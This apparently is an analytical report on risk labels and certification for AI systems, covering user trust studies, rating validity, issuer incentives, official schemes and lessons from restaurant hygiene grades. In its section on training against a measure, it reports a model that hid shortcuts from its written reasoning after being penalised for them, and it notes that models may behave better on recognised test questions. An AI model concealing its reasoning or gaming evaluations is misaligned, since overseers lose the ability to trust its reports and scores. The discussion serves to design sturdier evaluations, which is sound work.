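Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested formal verification directly. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a given property for every possible input, whereas an ordinary test covers only the inputs someone tried. For an automated investment adviser, the property might be that it never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client.

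In one study, 520 people imagined inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to hand over to an adviser. Each participant saw one of four advisers: an AI called FinBot with no assurance, a certified FinBot, a formally verified FinBot, or a certified human. The certificate came from TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for checking cars. The table shows the averages for the three versions of FinBot.

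| | No assurance | Certified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser, 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Money invested | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |

Trust did not rise, but the amounts invested went up. Tausch and colleagues suggest that assurance may influence behaviour without people noticing, though their tests give little support to this idea. Individual investments varied so much that the true effect could be anything from people investing about €3,000 less with the verified adviser than with the one without assurance to investing €12,000 more. The money was also imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose.

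The only clear effect was on how well people felt they understood FinBot. They had learned that a proof existed, but hardly anything about how it picks investments. A label can apparently make people feel they understand a system when they understand little of it, which is another reason to distrust surveys that ask readers whether a score is clear.

Tausch and colleagues then told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10 per cent a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent a year. Participants rated its dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after the gain and 3.42 after the loss, a far larger difference than any certificate or proof had made. Tausch and colleagues consider this a mistake, because returns depend on the market as well as on the adviser's quality. But participants had some reason to change their minds, because they had read that the returns were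 due to the adviser's strategy as well as the market.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree on whether a label raises trust, and they differ in several ways that could explain it.

| Study | Label | What each participant saw | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeuffer | Traffic light, no issuer named | All three colours and no label | Rose with the colour |
| Scharowski and colleagues | Swiss Digital Trust Label | Systems with and without the label | Rose |
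| Tausch and colleagues | TÜV certificate or mathematical proof | One adviser | None |

Whether people already know a label explains little about how they respond to it. TÜV is a household name in Germany, where Tausch and colleagues recruited their participants, yet its certificate had no effect. Pfeuffer's participants responded strongly to a label they had first seen minutes earlier. They already knew the traffic-light format it used, so a familiar format may matter more than a familiar label. Unfamiliarity could still explain why verification had no effect for FinBot, since people may ignore a seal they have never seen.

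There is better evidence that the issuer's credibility matters. Besides the result of Wischnewski and colleagues, *Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* reports an experiment in which 180 people judged job interviews run by AI. Their views of the procedure's fairness and the employer's attractiveness depended on how much they trusted the certification label. Several of the practitioners Fischer and colleagues interviewed wanted a central, independent issuer, although nearly half of those interviewed worried that such a body could be biased, bribed or tricked. However, people who trust institutions may be more trusting in general, in which case they would have trusted a labelled AI more whoever had issued the label. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning different issuers to the same label.

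Another possible reason is the level of trust people start from. Tausch and colleagues describe a "trust tipping point" theory, in which a seal helps only while trust is below a certain level. Their results don't fit it very well. Trust in FinBot without any assurance was 3.16 out of 5, and good investment results later raised people's trust in the advisers, so a lack of room for trust to rise doesn't explain why the certificate didn't work. The theory might still explain why the label used by Scharowski and colleagues had a larger effect in medicine and hiring, if people were more wary of AI there to begin with.

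All the studies in the table asked people directly how much they trusted the AI, so their disagreement can't come from measuring different outcomes. A difference in outcomes does explain why a label can succeed in one study and seem useless in another that measures spending or calibration.

The results most likely differ because only some participants could compare products. In both studies where trust rose, people saw products with and without the label, or with different colours, and could easily guess that the study was about the label. Tausch and colleagues showed each person only one adviser, so nobody could compare the certified FinBot with an unlabelled one. They also printed a warning that certification doesn't ensure that FinBot works correctly, which may have offset some of the label's reassurance. Researchers could test whether comparison matters by showing the same label to two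 groups, one that sees a single product and one that compares several.

If the explanation is right, the positive results apply best to buyers, such as a hospital choosing among ten chatbots. A certificate may have little effect on an employee whose company gives her one certified assistant, because she is in the same position as the people who saw only one FinBot.

### Whether trust follows quality

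Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, measured how well people's trust in an AI matched its real performance. They showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's score for the risk of melanoma, a second score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was. Ventura and colleagues could compare these ratings with the AI's results because they knew the correct diagnoses.

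Before the task, one group saw no example predictions. A second group saw predictions the AI made with high confidence, a third saw predictions it made with low confidence, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's prediction a great deal even though the lesion was the same.

Learning about the limitation affected only people's ratings of individual cases, and only compared with the group that saw no examples. It had no reliable effect on their general trust in the system, and people did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They also barely distinguished between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it accurate (the three ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93), so surveys that report trust and perceived accuracy as separate findings may be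 measuring the same opinion twice.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they received beforehand. Which of the five sets of cases people saw accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, while the introduction added about 3 per cent. Part of this difference comes from how calibration is calculated. Suppose everybody rated their trust at 70 whatever they saw, and the AI was right 70 per cent of the time in one set and 50 per cent in another. Their ratings would be off by 0 points with the first set and 20 with the second, so the set would explain all the variation in calibration even though it had no effect on trust. The trust ratings themselves are a fairer comparison, and there the two were nearly equal, with the set explaining 6.4 per cent of the variation and the introduction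 a further 5.4 per cent.

Other studies give clearer evidence that experience changes trust. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online study in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first made them trust the AI more and watch it less closely, but both effects weakened once they had used it. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes an experiment in which people trusted an AI less and less as its advice got worse. When the advice improved again, their trust did not return to its original level, so trust depended on the quality of the AI's past advice as well as its current advice.

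A label therefore probably has most influence before people have used a system, when they have nothing else to judge it by. For rare, severe harms such as biological weapons, using the system never gives people enough evidence to replace the label. A bank may use Tern for years without seeing a dangerous request, so a wrong grade could shape its trust for all that time. For everyday errors, a wrong grade does less lasting damage, although lower vigilance in the first weeks is still a risk when people are supposed to check the AI's work.

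### Regulators and professional operators

No published experiment on AI labels appears to have studied regulators or professional operators. Most participants were members of the public who imagined buying or using a product. The practitioners Fischer and colleagues interviewed come closest. They included a maintenance manager and an analytics platform manager at public service providers, but none worked as a regulator, and all of them looked at a still picture instead of supervising a running system. Some of the 21 people in the dashboard survey may have worked in policy, but Emmerson and colleagues didn't ask.

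Results from the public may not apply to regulators or professional buyers. A regulator has time to read the evidence and has to defend the decision afterwards. Tausch and colleagues expect that professional buyers might value a mathematical proof more than their participants did, because the buyers could work out what it guarantees. But meaningless colours swayed Pfeuffer's more knowledgeable participants more than the others, so expertise does not necessarily make people harder to mislead.

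The missing experiments would not be difficult to design. Researchers could show regulators pairs of systems, described by either labels or full test reports, and record how often and how quickly they identify the system that breaks a limit. For operators, they could simulate a shift with 50 AI agents, make a few misbehave, and count how many of those the operator stops in time and how many harmless ones she stops by mistake. Neither test relies on asking people how much they trust a system. Enough professionals would be harder to recruit than online volunteers, but research on hospital observation charts has included doctors and nurses as well as novices.

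## Keeping an indicator current and hard to game

The first label for Tern 2, "C (B–C), version 2.1, valid to 30 June 2027 or next update", leaves open which updates count. Developers change AI products constantly, and most changes don't affect safety. A label that lapsed at every change would rarely be valid, but one that lapsed only when the model got a new number could stay valid after a dangerous change.

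Suppose Tern would fail on half of the evaluator's requests without a filter, and its filter stops 80 per cent of those failures. The failure rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8), or 10 per cent, which is a C. Customers then complain that the filter blocks harmless messages, so the developer loosens it until it stops only 60 per cent of the failures. The rate rises to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20 per cent, which is a D. The evaluator's C is now out of date, even though the model is still version 2.1.

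An issuer needs several details to tie a rating to one product at one time.

| Detail | Entry for Tern | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 2.1 | A newly trained model inherits the old grade |
| Deployment settings | Standard filter, no tools | The developer loosens the filter, or a bank connects Tern to its payment system |
| Test date and edition | 20 November 2026, fourth edition | Readers compare results from an easy test and a hard one |
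| Expiry date | 30 June 2027 | Attackers find new jailbreaks while the product stays the same |
| Conditions for retesting | New model, filter or tool | Nobody knows which updates end the rating |

A model's behaviour can change substantially between minor versions. On peralice's cheating task, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 per cent. At the pace of Anthropic's releases in 2026, a rating valid for a year would cover four or five versions.

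Nobody can repeat a full evaluation after every change, but a short test can show whether one is needed. The evaluator could put 100 new requests to Tern and order a full retest after 16 or more failures. If Tern's true failure rate were still 10 per cent, chance would trigger a retest 4 per cent of the time. If the rate had risen to 20 per cent, the test would detect the increase 87 per cent of the time.

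### Machine-readable manifests

Software could do much of this checking if the details were in a standard file. The AI "nutrition label" by Wasi and colleagues is such a file, which they call a manifest. They give a full example for RawModel-1, an invented system that helps recruiters sort résumés.

| Part of the manifest | Entry for RawModel-1 | What a printed label could take from it |
|---|---|---|
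| Identity | Version 2.3.1, with a fingerprint of the model | Version |
| Dates | Tested 10 January 2026, issued 15 January | Test date |
| Intended use | Helping recruiters; no hiring decisions without human review | A one-line limit on use |
| Evaluation | Pass rate of 0.93 against prompt injection | A score or grade |
| Fairness | Gap of 0.04 between genders, threshold 0.05 | A pass mark |
| Monitoring | Incident rate and drift in performance | A link to current figures |
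| Evidence | Fingerprints of two audit reports, and a signature | The issuer's name |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so a buyer who has the model's files can check that they are the ones the evaluator tested. A customer who reaches the model over the internet has no files to check and must trust the company. A fingerprint of the weights alone would also not reflect the change to Tern's filter. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 would have the same fingerprint despite their different safeguards, so an issuer would need a second fingerprint for the filters and settings.

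The manifest's format has its own version number, separate from the system's, so software can identify which edition of the rules a file follows. Wasi and colleagues suggest that a standards body such as ISO revise the core format every few years, while sectors such as health add their own modules more often.

The example has no expiry date. Wasi and colleagues instead want certifiers to revoke a certificate if the incident rate or other live figures move away from the certified values. Revocation depends on somebody noticing the change, so a manifest should also have an expiry date.

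Each part of the manifest also corresponds to a legal duty. For example, the intended-use entries match the kind of duty the EU's AI Act sets to define a system's purpose, and the "map" function in NIST's risk framework. Each regulator can apply its own limits to the same file. But a printed label that includes the legal category should explain it. RawModel-1 is "high risk" because it affects people's jobs, and it would still be high risk with perfect test results. A buyer who saw those words next to a grade could mistake them for a test result.

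The example should report the number of attempts behind its pass rate of 0.93. With 100 attempts, the true rate could be between about 86 and 97 per cent, but with 10,000 it would be between 92.5 and 93.5 per cent. The example also needs an aggregation rule, because without one, two issuers could turn the same file into different grades.

A digital signature shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show that the figures were true, because a developer can sign the results of a badly chosen test. They want independent auditors to rerun evaluations on the same data.

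### Who issues the rating

User studies suggest that people's trust in a label depends partly on who issued it. Every kind of issuer has some reason to get a rating wrong.

| Issuer | Incentive problem | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Wants to sell the product, so may publish late or choose flattering tests | A deadline at release, and auditors who rerun some of the tests |
| Paid certifier | Depends on fees from the companies it rates | Someone else chooses and pays the certifier |
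| Independent group | May depend on donors, on other sales to developers or on access that developers can withdraw | Published funding, and tests through ordinary customer accounts |
| Public authority | May want to protect an industry, a policy or its own reputation | A legal duty to publish findings, and appeals to a separate body |

Developers know their systems best and can test them before release, but they also control what the public sees. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson said the model had been tested before release, but buyers couldn't use the results while they were unpublished.

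There is good experimental evidence that the way certifiers are paid affects how truthfully they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The experiment randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

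Singapore has started by addressing certifiers' competence. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes a programme to accredit outside testing firms, planned for launch by the third quarter of 2026. The foundation behind it points out that there is no clear definition of a qualified AI tester. Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, but accredited firms still want repeat business from their clients.

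Public authorities can demand evidence that private groups can't get, but they may keep it secret. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the pilot's first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, but didn't tell the public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and human review raised this to 84 per cent, which means reviewers approved about 58 per cent of the requests that the AI had not.

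### Official schemes in the United States and Singapore

The United States is about to drop one of the few official requirements for AI summaries. The health department, HHS (2023), finalised the requirement in December 2023 as part of a rule on algorithm transparency. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool in the software, such as a sepsis warning. The facts include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these summaries to a nutrition label in a letter about the plan to drop the requirement.

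A new rule ends the requirement for these summaries on 28 December 2026, a date confirmed in GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The government had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it still dropped the summaries. According to Nonalgorithmic, officials argued that clinicians rarely opened them during care, that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the rule against discrimination.

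A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some said that the real readers were the hospital's purchasing and safety teams. This is a strong reply, because a doctor on a night shift was unlikely to read 31 facts about a sepsis alert. The FDA also doesn't review many of these tools. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the same facts in their contracts, and again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small clinic may have to take what the supplier offers.

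Singapore has moved cautiously in the other direction. In May 2026 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the country might start with a voluntary framework and see how well labels worked before going further, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’* (2026). IMDA, the government's media and technology regulator, issued voluntary guidelines on 20 July, according to MLex's *Singapore issues transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026).

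IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* ask companies that offer chatbots to the public to provide a "chatbot info card". The card covers what the chatbot is for, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report a problem. Each part needs at least one specific statement, so "we take safety seriously" is not enough. The company should also show a short safety statement and a link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot.

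Under the guidelines, a company should consider revising the card if it switches to a significantly different model, changes its filters so that they intervene much more or less, adds a capability such as web browsing, or finds people using the chatbot for a risky purpose it wasn't designed for. Interface changes and minor model upgrades may not require a new card. The card can show its date and the chatbot's version. IMDA suggests reviewing the card every year or so even if nothing has changed.

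These conditions would suit a graded label too, except that a company can't know an upgrade is minor without testing it. Many companies also rent their models from a supplier. IMDA expects them to disclose only what they can reasonably find out, so a change by the supplier might never appear on the card.

IMDA requires no scores on the info card and sets no safety thresholds, which it thinks may be impractical across such varied uses, so the card is not a compact risk indicator in the sense used here. A buyer can compare what two companies chose to say but not how their chatbots performed. *Singapore proposes global standard to test generative AI systems to build trust* (Tao, 2026) describes a separate Singaporean plan that might help. It proposes common methods of benchmarking and attack testing, so that organisations can repeat and compare one another's results.

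A voluntary scheme may also leave large gaps. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58 per cent of later inspections led to a grade posted online. Among restaurants with an A, the better ones were less likely to disclose it, so a missing grade didn't always mean a bad result.

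### How restaurant grades went wrong

Many American cities require restaurants to post a letter grade for hygiene, and scholars have often cited these grades as a model of simple disclosure. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and concluded that the grades gave diners much less information than they seemed to. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A. In New York a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later, and letter grades, which the city introduced in 2010, had not discernibly reduced food poisoning. Inspectors also spent time settling grade disputes when they could have been dealing with more serious hazards.

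A New York restaurant gets points for violations and earns an A if it has 13 or fewer. barfblog's *Are NYC health inspectors inflating restaurant grades?* (2014) reports an analysis by Ben Wellington in which scores bunched at that limit. Restaurants can't control their points that precisely, so inspectors were probably overlooking small violations to let restaurants keep an A. A person or AI model judging Tern's answers could likewise overlook a failure if having one fewer would raise Tern's grade to a B. The evaluator can prevent this by hiding the running total and the chatbot's name from the judges.

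Restaurants could also prepare for inspections, because New York told them roughly when inspectors would return. In San Diego and Los Angeles, they could pay for a new inspection the next day. Repeat tests would be even more useful to an AI developer, because chance affects every result. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent limit, a model with a true failure rate of 6 per cent had a 23 per cent chance of keeping its grade. If its developer could take three independent tests and publish only the best result, the chance would be 1 − 0.77³, or about 54 per cent. An issuer should therefore register every test before it starts and publish all the results.

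Researchers still disagree about whether restaurant hygiene grades have made diners healthier. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 per cent after Los Angeles introduced grades in 1998. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) that this result did not hold up with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state, so cases there would have fallen afterwards even without grades.

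Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They still found a decline compared with central and northern California, but conceded that it was insignificant compared with the rest of the south. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, replied that Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995 and so missed the peak of the outbreak in 1994. With two more years of data, they found no evidence that the grades had affected admissions. The comparison with the rest of the south seems the fairest because the outbreak affected both groups, and that comparison provides little evidence that the grades worked.

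*Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* concludes that New York's restaurant grading policy led restaurants to comply better with food safety rules. But a grade can improve compliance without measurably affecting illness. Similarly, an AI developer could score better on a jailbreak test while its customers suffer just as much fraud.

### Training against a measure

An AI developer can adapt to a test far more thoroughly than a restaurant can, because training adjusts the model to whatever gets a better score. Google described an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026. In one training run, it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

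The number of shortcuts visible in a model's reasoning is the number it takes multiplied by the share it mentions. Training can reduce the visible number by lowering either one. Suppose a model takes 200 shortcuts and mentions 180 of them. After training against the visible ones, it still takes 200 but mentions only 70. The measured number has fallen by 61 per cent, but the behaviour hasn't improved. The measure is also less useful, because it now misses 130 shortcuts instead of 20. Google cites its own case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

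Training against a measure is harmless when the easiest way to improve the score is to make the model behave better. A developer that trains Tern on thousands of varied fraud requests will probably make it safer, and the score will rightly improve. If the developer trains on the evaluator's own 100 requests, Tern may learn to refuse only those requests.

A score can be misleading even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of Tern, each with a true failure rate of 10 per cent, tests them all on 400 requests and releases the one with the best result. If chance affects each result independently, the released version's measured failure rate will typically be about 7 per cent, which is a B, although all 20 deserve a C. The evaluator should test the chosen version again on new requests and grade only the second result.

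### Private tests, new tests and open results

Private test items may not stay private for long, because an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's service sends the developer every question. Using both public and private items helps to detect gaming. If a chatbot fails 2 per cent of 500 public items and 9 per cent of 500 equally hard private ones, its developer has probably trained on the public set.

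Changing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks but makes results harder to compare over time. An evaluator can correct for this by running an unchanged reference model on both sets. If the reference model fails 8 per cent of the old questions and 12 per cent of the new ones, its failure rate has risen by half. A rise in Tern's failure rate from 10 to 15 per cent, the same proportion, would then reflect the harder questions.

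Unannounced tests cost little to add. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho recommends less predictable inspections, because restaurants that know the date can clean up just beforehand. He also suggests moving the thresholds in places such as San Diego, where too many restaurants get the top grade. An AI evaluator could buy ordinary customer accounts and send a few test requests on random days. This would catch a developer that loosened its filters after the official test, but not a model that behaves better when it recognises test questions.

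Audits deter false ratings only if the penalty is large enough. If auditors check one rating in ten and always detect a false one, a developer that lies keeps the benefit nine times out of ten, so lying stops being profitable only when the penalty is more than nine times the benefit. If auditors checked half the ratings, the penalty would only have to exceed the benefit, but rerunning so many evaluations would be expensive.

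Wasi and colleagues would let developers choose their own measure of fairness and explain the choice, so that auditors can spot manipulation. But this choice also lets a developer try several measures and report the most flattering one. An indicator would be harder to exploit if it used a fixed measure and let developers report others alongside it.

Publishing raw results makes all the other remedies more effective. Ho and Wellington could expose the faults in restaurant grades because they had the scores behind the letters. With Tern's result on each request, outsiders could recalculate the grade under another rule, check the margin of error and look for bunching near a cut-off. Publishing the text of harmful requests and successful jailbreaks would help attackers and spoil the test, but the evaluator can release a numbered list of passes and failures without it. The evaluator can also publish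 the text of a request after retiring it from the test, once the developer has fixed the weakness it exposed.
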